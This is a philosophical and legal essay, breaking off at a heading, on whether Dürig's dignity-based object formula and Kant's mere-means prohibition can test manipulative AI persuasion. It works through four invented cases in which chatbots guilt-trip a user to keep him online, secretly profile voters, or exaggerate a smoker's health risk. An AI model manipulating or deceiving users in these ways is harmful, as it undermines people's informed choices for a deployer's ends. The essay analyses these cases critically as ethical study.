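# Human dignity as a test for manipulative AI persuasion

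## What is the object formula, and what would make it a workable test?

Under the object formula, a rule of German constitutional law, someone violates a person's human dignity by degrading them to an object or a mere means. The constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig stated the rule in *Der Grundrechtssatz von der Menschenwürde* (1956), an article on the dignity clause that opens West Germany's constitution, and the Federal Constitutional Court has used versions of it for decades. Its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who in 1785 made "never merely as a means" part of what he took to be the supreme principle of morality.

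People now talk to AI systems about their health, their politics and their loneliness, and the replies sometimes change what they believe or do. Developers (the companies that build and train these systems) and deployers (whoever offers them to users for some purpose) both need a way to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. The object formula is an obvious candidate because it is short, courts have long used it, and people without legal training can understand the complaint "he was just using me". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study led from Google DeepMind, already uses similar vocabulary. It names dignity, along with harm and autonomy, as a central consideration in judging influence, and says people are most clearly treated as mere means when the influencer is malign or indifferent to their interests. It is much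 less clear whether the formula is precise enough to use in a system's written instructions or on a scoring sheet.

### Kant's formula and Dürig's

Kant's principle, which philosophers call the formula of humanity, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in anyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because it allows some uses of people. Customers and waiters use each other to get meals and tips, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* observes, and neither wrongs the other. Kant's own example of the forbidden kind of use is someone who borrows money on a promise to repay it that they don't intend to keep. The lender, Kant wrote, "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him". Philosophers still disagree about what turns using someone into merely using them, and their accounts yield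 different verdicts.

The second half of the principle is the mere-means prohibition, and Kant meant it absolutely. Kantians say a surgeon may not take organs from one unwilling person, even to save five patients. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, accounts for this by arguing that dignity is a status for others to respect rather than a value for them to increase. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's remark that a Kant who thought in terms of value would have told us to minimise the use of people as means. The distinction matters for software because developers usually train AI systems to raise or lower some score. A system that aimed to minimise the total amount of manipulation in the world might manipulate one user to stop him from manipulating ten others, which Kant's principle forbids.

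The prohibition is also incomplete. On Kant's view, showing contempt for someone is wrong even if you don't use them at all, so an AI system's reply could pass a mere-means test and still be bad.

In Dürig's best-known wording, translated into English, human dignity is violated when the concrete human being is degraded to an object, to a mere means, to a replaceable quantity. *Menschenwürde als Einheitsideal in Kants Grundlegung* (Hien, 2016) quotes this wording from Dürig's commentary on the constitution. The 1956 article also has a narrower sentence, in which the violation is making an individual the object of a state procedure.

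It is unclear how much of this Dürig took from Kant. Hien writes that Dürig invoked Kant, and Durner's *Staatsrecht II*, a lecture for law students at Bonn, presents the formula as following Kant. But von der Pfordten (2009), in *On the Dignity of Man in Kant*, reports that Dürig nowhere refers to Kant when he interprets human dignity. A Japanese study of the same subject, *カント実践哲学における尊厳の意味*, says only that Dürig does not expressly mention the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle. Dürig probably borrowed Kant's language without citing him. His "mere means" echoes Kant's *bloß als Mittel*, and "replaceable quantity" recalls Kant's contrast between things with a price, which have equivalents, and beings with dignity, which have none.

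Kant did not always connect these ideas as Dürig did. In the *Groundwork* (1785), he attached dignity to a different version of his principle, in which people make the moral law they live under. Von der Pfordten argues that Kant explained dignity through being an end in oneself only in a later work. So a lawyer or an engineer cannot simply look up the meaning of the object formula in Kant.

Dürig's formula also differs from Kant's in its grammar. Kant addresses a person who is about to act, whereas Dürig uses the passive voice to describe a person being degraded, without specifying who degrades them or with what intention. That might make the formula suitable for judging persuasion by a machine, whose intentions are doubtful. It also makes the formula broader, since a person can become an object without being used as a tool. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an usher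 shoves a spectator aside to reach a child in danger of falling from a balcony. The spectator is an obstacle, and arguably the usher doesn't use her at all.

### What Article 1 protects

Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, begins "Human dignity is inviolable" and requires all state authority to respect and protect it. In *The Basic Law at 60*, Mahlmann traces the clause's standing largely to the memory of Nazism and notes that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats its core wording.

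Horst Dreier, a legal philosopher at Würzburg, set out in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2001) what German courts and scholars broadly agree the clause covers. It protects people against slavery, systematic discrimination, and grave attacks on body and mind, among which Dreier lists torture, brainwashing and severe humiliation. It also supports a claim on the state for the material minimum a person needs to exist. Brainwashing is the item closest to persuasion, but it is much more severe than a chatbot making a user feel guilty.

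Everyone has this dignity, whatever their traits, achievements or social status. According to the court passage reproduced in *Menschenwürde als staatskritische Absolutheitsregel* (2006), nobody can take it away, but others can violate the claim to respect that comes with it. The protection is absolute, so a court may not weigh dignity against competing interests as it does with most basic rights, and even a constitutional amendment cannot remove the guarantee.

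Lawyers have reason to be careful about what they apply such a strong clause to. Many describe violations of dignity rather than define it, and they mainly use the object formula to do so. In the Constitutional Court's version, as Durner gives it, the state may not make a person its "mere object" in a way that calls their subject quality into question in principle. Subject quality is a person's standing as someone who decides and has rights.

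Article 1 binds the state, though the state's duty to protect can extend to private conduct. Most chatbots belong to companies, so applying the object formula to a chatbot means using the idea without most of the law that surrounds it.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Rational persuasion influences a person by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's judgement, for instance by playing on a bias or an anxiety, though theorists dispute the exact definition. Deception aims to make someone believe something false. Coercion, such as a serious threat of violence, leaves a person no acceptable alternative.

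These definitions are close to the ones Gabriel and colleagues use. The categories overlap, since deception may be a special case of manipulation, or the other way round. Some also have vague boundaries. For example, incentives range from easily resistible to irresistible, with no clear point at which coercion begins.

Gabriel and colleagues also keep moral verdicts out of their definitions. When they call a reply manipulative, they describe how it works and leave open whether it was wrong. If that is right, sorting a reply into one of the four categories does not settle whether it was wrong, and we would need the object formula to decide that.

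### Four cases

Four invented cases give the formula something to work on.

In the vaccination case, a woman asks an AI assistant whether the flu jab is worth having at her age. It gives her true reasons, with sources she can check, and mentions that vaccinated people sometimes catch flu anyway. She says she would rather not. The assistant accepts this and drops the subject.

In the farewell case, a man tells a companion chatbot, which its maker markets as a friend, that he is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it has been looking forward to this evening all day and will be lonely when he leaves. He stays another forty minutes, and the company earns more the longer its users stay.

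In the campaign case, a political party's chatbot infers each voter's personality from the way they type and chooses which facts to present accordingly. It gives an anxious voter the burglary figures and her easy-going neighbour the party's plans for the park. Every statement is true, and neither voter knows that the chatbot has inferred their personality.

In the smoker case, a health assistant tells a man that his risk of dying within ten years is several times higher than the evidence supports. He becomes frightened, quits smoking and is better off for it. The assistant exaggerated for his sake, and nobody else gains anything.

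The vaccination case is plain rational persuasion, and the farewell case is manipulation on almost any definition. The campaign and smoker cases are harder. In the campaign case, no sentence is false and each voter receives a reason she can inspect, but she cannot inspect why she received that particular reason. The smoker case is clearly deception, but it is hard to judge by the object formula because the aim is the smoker's own health. If a mere means has to serve somebody else's purpose, the smoker is not a mere means. Still, the assistant has taken away his chance to decide on true information, so Dürig's "object" may fit better here than his "mere means".

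None of the four is a case of coercion. Gabriel and colleagues note that people generally know when they are being coerced. The difficult boundary for AI persuasion is between kinds of influence that people can fail to notice.

### Five requirements

For the object formula to count as a workable test of AI persuasion, it would have to meet at least these requirements.

1. It sorts the clear cases correctly. The vaccination reply has to pass and the farewell reply has to fail. The bare idea of using someone will not separate them, since the deployer of the vaccination assistant may also have something to gain. It might be an insurer that would rather not pay for a hospital stay.
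2. Trained people agree on its verdicts. A test is determinate when different competent people who apply it to the same facts reach the same verdict. Raw agreement can flatter a test if most replies are harmless. Two raters who each label 90 per cent of replies "fine" at random will agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9² + 0.1²) without reading a word. Real agreement has to beat that figure, and it has to hold up on cases like the campaign chatbot.
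3. It rests on observable facts. A rater can read the transcript, the deployer's instructions and perhaps some records of training. She cannot see an intention, and the remark by Gabriel and colleagues about malign or indifferent influencers depends on one. They themselves doubt that an AI assistant can literally intend to deceive. Either the test does without intention, or somebody has to say which visible facts stand in for it.
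4. It can be applied before acting. The system needs the answer while it is composing the reply, so the test cannot wait to find out whether the man in the farewell case regretted his forty minutes. Outcomes are poor evidence in any case. Beliefs and actions have many causes, and often nobody can tell whether a given attempt at influence succeeded.
5. It adds something that narrower criteria lack. "Say nothing false" already rules out what the health assistant told the smoker. "Do not use guilt to keep users online" rules out the farewell reply. If rules like these reach every verdict that the object formula reaches, a developer should write those rules and leave dignity out of it. The campaign case is the natural place to look for a surplus. The smoker case is another, since the formula might explain why a good outcome does not excuse the lie.

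The last requirement is in tension with the demands for agreement and observable facts. The easiest way to get raters to agree is to replace "degraded to a mere means" with a checklist of items such as a false statement, an appeal to guilt, or a concealed sponsor. But the better the checklist is, the less the formula adds to it.

### Writing a rule and scoring by it

A developer could use the formula in a specification or an evaluation. A specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave, used to train or instruct it. An evaluation scores what a system did against a stated standard.

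A specification has to guide a system's conduct in conversations that nobody foresaw. Broad language can help if it comes with examples and explanations. The text can also leave room for judgement, so a system in doubt can choose the more cautious reply or tell the user openly what it is trying to persuade them of. Raters, however, have to score every transcript, the score must not depend on which rater gives it, and somebody has to set the pass mark in advance. "Never treat the user as a mere means" might improve a system's behaviour as an instruction and still be useless for scoring, because raters would interpret it differently. A count of guilt-laden phrases in goodbye messages is easy to score but makes a poor instruction, since a system could avoid those phrases and keep people online by other means.

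The system and the rater also have different information. The system has its instructions and the conversation so far when it composes a reply, while a rater has the finished transcript and can compare hundreds of transcripts. In the campaign case, a rater who reads a single conversation sees a true statement about burglary and nothing to object to. She can detect the tailoring only by comparing what anxious and easy-going voters heard, or by reading the party's instructions to the chatbot. A specification needs no such comparison, because it can forbid the system to choose facts based on inferred personality.

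## When does using a person become using them merely as a means?

Nearly every modern account of the mere-means prohibition interprets a short passage in Kant's *Groundwork* about a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan. Kant wrote that because the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing, the lender also cannot "himself contain the end of this action." The sentence refers to both consent and ends, but Kant did not explain either in detail.

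The passage raises the questions of whether the borrower uses the lender at all and whether he uses him merely as a means. The borrower clearly uses the lender, but with persuasion it is often unclear whether one person is using another. In the smoker case, for example, the lie is for the man's own good.

### Using someone at all

You don't use people just by benefiting from them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes isn't using the stranger. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein, who wrote that entry, proposed in 2013 that one person uses another if she intentionally does something to or with him to achieve an end, and intends his presence or participation to contribute to it. By this definition, an usher who shoves a spectator aside to save a child isn't using the spectator, who contributes nothing to the rescue. But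 a doctor who treats a patient to save his life is using him, an implication the philosopher Derek Parfit found implausible.

The Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), argues instead that you use someone only if, in your own reasoning for acting, that person serves to promote your ends. She imagines a woman at a music festival who sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a large bag, but is actually a man who has drunk himself into a coma. On Kleingeld's account, the woman is not using the man, because in her own reasoning she is using a bag, even though an onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat.

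She also points out that Kant's verb is *brauchen*, to use, where two influential English translations have "treat". "Treat" is broader. A passer-by who gives CPR to an unconscious jogger treats her in some way, but on Kleingeld's view he doesn't use her, because his means of saving her life is the CPR, not the jogger. This distinction seems too fine to rely on heavily, since giving CPR involves pressing on her chest.

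*The Use of the Formula of Humanity* (2022) objects that if the formula covers only people we use, then even its demand to respect others as ends gives us no duties to anyone else. The proposed remedy is to read the ban on mere means as being about how we use people, and the demand to respect them as ends as being about how we treat them. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, a reply to her critics, Kleingeld (2024) allows that "treating" may well be the right word for that demand.

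Under either definition, the companion's maker uses the man the companion keeps awake, and the party uses the voter whose vote it wants. Kerstein's definition would also count the smoker as used, like the doctor's patient, because the smoker's fear is supposed to make him quit. Kleingeld's may not, because under it he seems more like the jogger.

### Could the other person agree?

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes literally Kant's claim that the deceived lender "cannot possibly" agree to how he is treated. On her reading, something must make his agreement impossible, and it isn't enough that he would object if he knew.

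Korsgaard asks what happens if a lender knows that a borrower's promise to repay is false but wants him to have the money anyway. The lender can dismiss the promise and hand over the money, or pretend to believe it. In neither case has he accepted a false promise, since nobody who knows that a promise is false can accept it in the ordinary way. So agreement requires knowing what is going on, which deception prevents, and having some power over it, which coercion removes. An action that depends on another person's ignorance or powerlessness treats that person as a mere means, because they cannot assent to it. Korsgaard reads Kant's remark about ends in the same way, since the false promise prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to the borrower's real purpose.

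On Korsgaard's account, a deceiver works out what will produce the desired response, and the victim's reason is "worked, like a machine". She extends the charge to every attempt to control people other than by appealing to their reason. Some of her examples are very mild, such as tidying up an anecdote or placing a certain emphasis to be sure of the reaction one wants. By that standard, a lot of ordinary conversation is wrong.

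She acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote. An argument has to be presented somehow, she says, and it may be impossible to put a case to someone who admires you without taking some advantage of the admiration. She suggests that Plato was working on whether a speaker's attractions can draw a listener towards the reasons instead of distracting him from them. A test of persuasion probably needs this distinction, but she doesn't explain there how to draw it.

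A standard objection is that Korsgaard's test condemns too much. In Kerstein's example, some young hikers are without water and unsure of the way down a mountain, and they follow a hiker who knows the terrain. They stay out of sight because they are embarrassed, so he never gets to choose whether to help them. On Korsgaard's test they seem to treat him merely as a means, though he loses nothing and most people would hardly blame them. The philosopher Lina Papadaki would add a condition, that the hiker must have had a right to make that choice. This gives the answer most people want, but we then need a theory of rights to apply the test. The campaign case has the same problem, since it's unclear whether a voter has a right to know why she is reading about burglary.

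Kleingeld objects that the test also condemns too little. The surgeon who takes a man's organs to save five patients passes the test even if the man refused, because nothing in the nature of the act makes consent impossible. A radical altruist could have agreed to die for the five, and the surgeon would still have been doing the same thing.

Korsgaard's own text contains an answer to this: "You cannot wrest from me what I freely give to you". An act described as wresting organs from someone depends on his powerlessness and fails her test, but the same act described as taking organs passes. The verdict depends on the description, and the test includes no rule for choosing one. Someone scoring the campaign chatbot would have the same choice between "told a voter the burglary figures" and "told a voter the burglary figures after secretly profiling her as anxious".

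Onora O'Neill argues that you use people merely as means if they cannot consent to your maxim, the principle on which you act. People cannot consent to a deceiver's maxim because deception works only while he hides it. A mugger may be open about his maxim, but he leaves his victim no choice between consent and dissent.

In Kleingeld's counterexample, you are drowning, and someone whose maxim is never to help anyone hears you crying for help and walks on. You cannot agree to his maxim, so on O'Neill's test he uses you merely as a means, even though he isn't using you for anything. Kant classed refusing help as a different kind of wrong. O'Neill could easily meet this objection by applying her condition only to people the agent does use.

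The jogger is a harder case because she is unconscious and can neither agree nor refuse. If O'Neill's condition requires a real chance to refuse, the passer-by who resuscitates her does wrong. We could apply the condition only when the agent himself has made the other person unable to consent, but then a man who assaults someone drugged by a stranger would escape the charge of using the victim merely as a means, as long as he had no part in the drugging.

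Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, replies on O'Neill's behalf that her test applies only to an agent's fundamental maxim. People who plan a surprise party lie, but their fundamental maxim is one of friendship, which the guest of honour can agree to. He also stresses her point that consent depends on background conditions. Some uses of force, such as a state's enforcement of its laws, may help create the conditions in which people can consent at all.

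Kahn admits that this might strike some readers as sophistical, because we end up asking when a deception really counts as a deception. The problem is serious for AI persuasion, because the developer of the health assistant could describe its fundamental maxim as helping people to live longer and the inflated risk as a detail. O'Neill warned that a deception that is harmless between friends might, on other maxims, be "unacceptable paternalism". But someone still has to decide which maxim was fundamental, and they can't do that from a transcript alone.

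### Would it be rational to agree?

Parfit read Kant as forbidding us to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. To apply this test, we imagine that the person understands what we propose and its effects, and that her answer will decide whether we go ahead. She can rationally consent if she has sufficient reasons to say yes. Her reasons can concern her own life or be impartial, such as the fact that the act would save many strangers. Often she has sufficient reasons either to consent or to refuse.

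The jogger has every reason to agree to CPR, so she poses no problem here. The organ donor does pose one, because he has strong reasons to refuse, but the five lives may also give him sufficient reason to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a surgeon who follows Parfit's rule might therefore not be using the man merely as a means, even if the man pleads with him to stop. Parfit thought the same about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, and he took this as a reason to reject the principle he found in Kant.

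Kleingeld thinks we should reject the rational-consent reading of Kant, because he nowhere says that we may steal or make false promises whenever the victim could rationally agree. In her 2024 reply, she adds that this view would let people rob rich misers for a good cause, since misers have a duty to help the needy and could therefore rationally consent. Her objection is about how to interpret Kant, so someone who only wants a good test of persuasion might dismiss it.

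However, the rational consent test has a problem with deception that shouldn't be dismissed. If being lied to benefits someone enough, he has sufficient reason to consent to it. A smoker, for example, could rationally accept a frightening falsehood in exchange for extra years of life. So the test would permit an AI assistant to deceive people for their own good, with the assistant or its developer deciding what counts as their good.

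Parfit also suggested a rough, more literal definition of "merely", on which we use someone merely as a means if we use him and regard him as a mere tool, whose wellbeing and moral claims we ignore and whom we would treat in whatever way best served our aims. He then imagined a gangster who regards a barista this way but pays her for his coffee. The gangster's attitude is vile, but he has done nothing wrong. If that is right, evidence that a company regards its users as revenue wouldn't by itself show that its chatbot manipulates them.

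### Did the person agree?

A simpler test is whether the person actually consented. Robert Nozick and T. M. Scanlon have both discussed the idea that we use people merely as means when we use them without their consent. This test gives the right answer about the false promise, because the lender agreed to a loan and the borrower never intended to repay it. Of these tests, it is also the closest to what most people mean by "he was just using me".

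But some consent is worthless, such as that of someone who hands his wallet to a gunman or agrees because of a lie. Philosophers call such consent spurious. O'Neill adds that consent is also spurious if the other party would have gone ahead despite a refusal. Kleingeld thinks we can deal with the problem, at least in principle, by requiring genuine consent and listing what makes it genuine. The person must be mature and competent, and must understand which end she is to serve and how. Her agreement must not result from deceit, misinformation or manipulation.

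The last item on that list is a problem for anyone who wants to use the mere-means prohibition to identify manipulation. We would have to know that a reply was manipulative before we could say that the user's consent was spurious and that the deployer therefore merely used him. The man in the farewell case did choose to stay. To say that his choice doesn't count, we need an independent account of what was wrong with making him feel guilty. Korsgaard's conditions of knowledge and power avoid this circularity, since we don't have to identify manipulation to check what he knew and whether he could leave. But they may not be enough. He can log off at any moment, and the plea might work even if he knows that a chatbot doesn't get lonely. In that case, the objection to the farewell reply rests on her further claim about persuasion that distracts people from their reasons.

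The jogger case is a problem for actual consent too, and a stranger case raises the opposite problem. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who selects members of a persecuted group for dangerous medical experiments. One of them sincerely agrees because he is an act-utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is whichever does the most good overall, and he believes the results will benefit enough people to outweigh his own agony. The dictator neither knows nor cares that he agrees, and she laughs when she hears about it. If consent alone is the test, she uses all the others merely as means, but not him. Yet she treats them all in the same way and for the same reason, so it is odd to say that she wrongs only some of them in this respect.

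### Consent as a limiting condition

Kleingeld solves this by keeping actual consent but asking what role it plays in the agent's reasoning. A uses B merely as a means if and only if A uses B for A's ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on B's consent. Consent here means B's genuine, actual agreement to serve that end in that way. If B doesn't agree, A must find another means, or postpone or drop the end.

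Her evidence comes partly from Kant's remarks about servants. In lectures from the months when he was writing the *Groundwork*, he said that a servant under contract "must also will it". An applicant may approve of an employer's maxim about fair wages but might still prefer a job elsewhere. She has to agree to the job itself. This counts against O'Neill's focus on maxims, and against every account on which it is enough that a person could have agreed.

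On Kleingeld's account, the dictator now wrongs all her victims, since she would have gone ahead without anyone's consent. She still wrongs them if she uses only volunteers because she finds that funny. Claudia Blöser, a critic of the account, proposed a dictator who uses only volunteers, confident of finding enough of them, and objected that this dictator would not count as using them merely as a means. Kleingeld replies that Blöser left out the words "as a matter of moral principle". A dictator who prefers volunteers because they put up less resistance is following a preference that she would drop if it became inconvenient.

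Kleingeld's account is persuasive about dictators, but it is hard to apply when scoring transcripts. Suppose two companies run vaccination assistants that stop as soon as the user says no. One company designed its assistant this way out of respect for users, and the other because pestering people loses customers. On this account, the second company may be using its users merely as means, even though the conversations are identical.

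Two of Kleingeld's ideas reduce the problem of judging an action without knowing the agent's maxim. The first is that medical researchers meet their duty to obtain informed consent by following procedures that make sure people understand and volunteer. An auditor can inspect those procedures. The second starts from Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the normal price out of self-interest. His action accords with duty even though his maxim is bad. Kleingeld infers that some outward actions are always forbidden, namely those that nobody can perform without using someone merely as a means. She includes stealing, deceiving and taking organs from an unsuspecting person. A rater could look for such actions without knowing anyone's maxim, but would miss whatever is wrong only because of the reasoning behind it.

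Irina Schumski asked whether it is enough for the agent to believe that she has consent. Kleingeld says yes, provided that the agent isn't to blame if she is mistaken. A careful researcher doesn't use anyone merely as a means if a volunteer's twin tricks the researcher by posing as the volunteer. But a man who ignores a woman's visible discomfort and believes that she consents to sex is to blame, because he ought to have noticed. A deployer would be similarly to blame if it ignored signs in its own records that users didn't understand what they were agreeing to.

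Kerstein's objection is about an unconscious patient in an emergency room. Only an experimental treatment can save him, so the doctor enrols him in a study of it. He hasn't consented, yet it seems wrong to say that she merely uses him. Kleingeld answers that we may presume consent to life-saving treatment until we learn otherwise, but not to the study. Researchers would normally ask the patient as soon as possible and remove his data if he refuses.

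Melissa Seymour Fahmy argued that, on Kleingeld's account, a well-meaning rescuer would still be using the jogger merely as a means, but the presumption of consent resolves that objection too. Fahmy also argued that the account cannot explain theft, because a thief need not think about the owner at all. Kleingeld replies that a person's property belongs to them in such a way that anyone who uses it without their consent uses them. This seems weaker than Kleingeld's other replies, because she defined use by the agent's reasoning, and a thief's reasoning may not include the owner.

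These answers rely mostly on presumed consent, which has its own risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case, from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which someone positions herself so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She hasn't asked him, but presumably he wouldn't mind. If that is enough, a party could say the same about voters it has profiled. In Kleingeld's own example, presumed consent covers CPR because the jogger cannot answer and will die if nobody acts. It doesn't cover the would-be hero who rescues her for fame and posts photographs of himself doing it. A user in the middle of a chat can answer, so a deployer has little reason to presume consent.

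### Does the phrase do any work?

Since every account has counterexamples, some philosophers doubt whether "merely as a means" is worth defining. Allen Wood, a prominent interpreter of Kant, says people make far too much of the phrase. He thinks it implies no concrete duties and plays "no role whatever" in the content of Kant's formula of humanity. On his reading, the formula's whole content is the demand to respect humanity as an end.

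Kleingeld answers Wood with evidence from Kant's text. Kant illustrates the formula with four examples, which he divides into two pairs. In the first pair, which includes the false promise, the agent uses humanity merely as a means. In the second, which includes refusing to help, he only fails to promote it as an end. If Wood were right, the pairs would not differ in this way, because the agent fails to promote humanity in all four examples. Kant also repeats the prohibition in later works and uses it to identify particular duties.

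This is a good reply to Wood's interpretation. His practical doubt is harder to answer, and Fahmy nearly concedes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fahmy's account, X uses Y merely as a means if and only if X uses Y and in doing so violates a duty that X owes to Y. This easily handles the jogger case, since the rescuer breaches no duty to her. But we can't apply the definition until we know what the duties are, and once we know that an act violates one, we already know it is wrong. The phrase "merely as a means" then identifies the kind of wrong. A developer who adopted Fahmy's definition would still have to write the list of duties.

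*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* rejects every reading based on consent. It argues that consent cannot be enough to make use acceptable, because servile people agree to let others use them as mere means. It also argues that *einstimmen*, the verb usually translated as "agree" in Kant's false-promise passage, is closer to "align" or "attune". The paper collects twenty passages where Kant uses the word or its relatives, and judges that "consent" would be strained or nonsensical in sixteen of them. In one, for instance, Kant speaks of an opinion's *Einstimmung* with the moral law, where "consent" would make no sense. This evidence weakens the case for consent but does not refute it, because the other four passages allow that meaning, and so does the remark about servants.

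*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* offers no replacement condition. Whether an action uses someone merely as a means depends on what the action means, and deciding that takes judgement and a thorough knowledge of the agent's culture, circumstances and intentions. The paper compares this to the way the US Supreme Court interprets "cruel and unusual punishment" in the light of evolving standards of decency. Trained people might still agree in their judgements, as lawyers often do about such phrases. Finding out would require giving people cases and comparing their answers, because studying the definition wouldn't show whether they agree.

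Kerstein instead responds to the counterexamples by keeping the prohibition but letting other moral reasons outweigh it, for instance when using one person would save a million from a nuclear attack. This fits many people's intuitions better than Kant's absolute rule. It would also let a developer argue that the benefits of some manipulation justify it, which is the kind of trade-off people usually appeal to dignity to rule out.

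### The four cases

Whether a machine can have a maxim is a separate dispute, so in the table the deployer is the agent and the reply is the deployer's action. The deployer of the vaccination assistant is assumed to want only to inform people. "Fail" means that the deployer uses the person merely as a means.

| Account | Vaccination | Farewell | Campaign | Smoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard: could the person know and refuse? | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Fail |
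| O'Neill: could the person agree to the maxim? | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Unclear |
| Parfit: could the person rationally consent? | Pass | Probably fail | Depends on the party | Pass |
| Bare actual consent | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail, if he is used |
| Kleingeld: is consent a limiting condition? | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

Fahmy's account has no row in the table because we can't use it to judge a case until we specify what duties deployers have. If they have a duty to tell users the truth, the smoker's assistant fails the test. The campaign chatbot fails only if they also have something like a duty not to profile voters secretly.

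The accounts nearly agree about the farewell case. Only Parfit's leaves much room for doubt, since the man may have enjoyed the conversation enough to have had good reason to agree to it. The accounts differ more on the campaign. Korsgaard's test depends on whether the message would still work if the voter knew how the chatbot had chosen it, which is an empirical question. By her broader remark about emphasis, the chatbot fails either way. O'Neill's verdict depends on the maxim. A voter could accept "tell each person the true facts most likely to interest her", which is what canvassers have always done, but not a maxim that includes hiding the method from her. The voter has not agreed to any of this, so the party fails on bare actual consent and on Kleingeld's account.

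Parfit's test gives the oddest result, because the same message could pass when one party sends it and fail when another does. If one party's victory would be much better for everyone, the voter may have sufficient impartial reasons to let that party profile her. Two raters with opposite politics would therefore reach different verdicts on the message until they agreed about which party's victory would be better.

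Korsgaard and Parfit reach opposite conclusions about the smoker, because the assistant works his reason like a machine but also does him a favour that he could rationally accept. Kleingeld's position is difficult to work out. If the assistant's only end is his health, he resembles the jogger, and the prohibition doesn't apply because nobody uses him. Yet in her reply she lists deceiving among the actions that people can perform only by using someone merely as a means. Perhaps she would say that the assistant uses his fear and his trust to bring about a result he hasn't chosen. In that case, helping someone can be a way of using him, and she would have to revise which cases, like the jogger's, she exempts from the prohibition.

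Even the verdict on the vaccination case depends on what we assume about the deployer. Suppose it is an insurer that wants to avoid paying for hospital stays and doesn't say so. Everything the assistant tells the woman is true, and it would still drop the subject if she declined. But if she agrees to the jab, she serves an end she doesn't know about. On Kleingeld's account, she hasn't genuinely consented to being used, and on Korsgaard's, she never got to choose whether to contribute to the insurer's end. The insurer would pass Parfit's test, since she has good reason to want the jab whoever saves money by it. Telling her at the start who runs the assistant and what they stand to gain would remove the objection on Kleingeld's and Korsgaard's accounts.

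## What has the object formula decided in the German Constitutional Court?

Judges cannot leave a case marked "unclear", as we did with the campaign chatbot. The Federal Constitutional Court has had to decide cases with the object formula for more than half a century, so its decisions are good evidence of what the formula can settle. The formula has settled less than its fame suggests, since in four of the five leading cases the judges started from it but needed something else to reach their answer.

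### Secret wiretaps (1970)

After 1945 the Western occupying powers opened letters and listened to telephone calls in Germany, and they kept the right to do so until German authorities had similar powers. Parliament created those powers in 1968 by amending the constitution. Under the new Article 10, a statute could allow surveillance in defence of the state or the democratic order without anyone telling the person concerned. The amendment, which the European Court of Human Rights later quoted in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, also let parliament replace "legal remedy through the courts" with scrutiny by bodies it chose.

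The government of Hesse challenged the amendment, and several judges and lawyers brought complaints of their own. Unlike an ordinary statute, which must respect the whole constitution, an amendment can be struck down only if it violates one of the few principles that Article 79(3) puts beyond amendment, which include dignity. Hesse relied on an expert opinion from Dürig himself, who thought this was a textbook violation of dignity because the state gave people no part in any procedure and so treated them as objects of its activity. Five of the eight judges disagreed with him.

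In the Court's judgment of 15 December 1970, the majority held that nobody can say in general when dignity is violated. Judges have to look at the particular case, and a principle such as the ban on degrading people to objects only indicates the direction in which to look. This caution was justified because the law constantly makes people do things regardless of their interests, and in that sense everyone is often its object. The majority therefore held that treatment violates dignity only if it calls the person's status as a subject into question in principle, or shows an arbitrary disregard for dignity in the particular case. Officials carrying out a law violate dignity only if their treatment of a person expresses contempt for the value people have simply as persons.

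With these conditions in place, the majority could uphold the wiretaps fairly easily. The state kept them secret because they would otherwise fail, not out of contempt for the people it listened to. The majority compared the wiretaps to a doctor's legal duty to report certain matters to the authorities, and to police inquiries that turn out to be groundless. It conceded that respecting someone as a subject normally means letting him argue his case in court, and that leaving him to officials' arbitrary decisions would violate his dignity. But it read the amendment as requiring an independent review body as effective as a court.

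Judges Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) objected in dissent that the contempt condition would shrink the unamendable guarantee to a ban on bringing back torture, the pillory and the methods of the Third Reich. Officials can treat people as things even with the best of intentions. The dissenters cited earlier decisions under which the state violated dignity if it made a person its mere object and summarily disposed of him. They thought this principle set a standard directly. A state that may listen in on innocent people, never tell them and keep them out of court disposes of their private lives in exactly this way. The dissenters answered the point that everyone is an object of the law by arguing that someone who has to obey the law is still an active member of the legal community, because he can contest what officials do to him.

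The dissenters seem right about good intentions. A state could drug a witness to find a kidnapped child without feeling contempt for the witness. Their direct standard is harder to defend. *Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017), a critical essay on the dignity clause, quotes their sentence about it, questions which standards they can mean, and concludes that nobody can apply such a principle to facts the way lawyers apply a rule. The dissenters relied heavily on the lack of a right to go to court, which is much more definite than the idea of being an object.

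The judges may also have been less divided over the formula than the vote suggests, because they disagreed about what the amendment allowed. The majority read it as permitting surveillance only where concrete facts pointed to anti-constitutional activity and other methods had failed. Geller and the other dissenters found no such limits in the text, and they quoted members of parliament who had described the new review as political rather than judicial. A judge who accepted the majority's conditions could still have dissented because he or she did not find them in the amendment.

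The challengers won on only one point. The statute that put the amendment into effect forbade officials ever to tell people about the surveillance. According to the Strasbourg court's summary in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, the German court struck down this ban for cases in which telling the person would not jeopardise the purpose of the surveillance. It relied on proportionality, the principle that the state may restrict a right no further than a legitimate purpose requires, rather than on the object formula.

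### Life imprisonment (1977)

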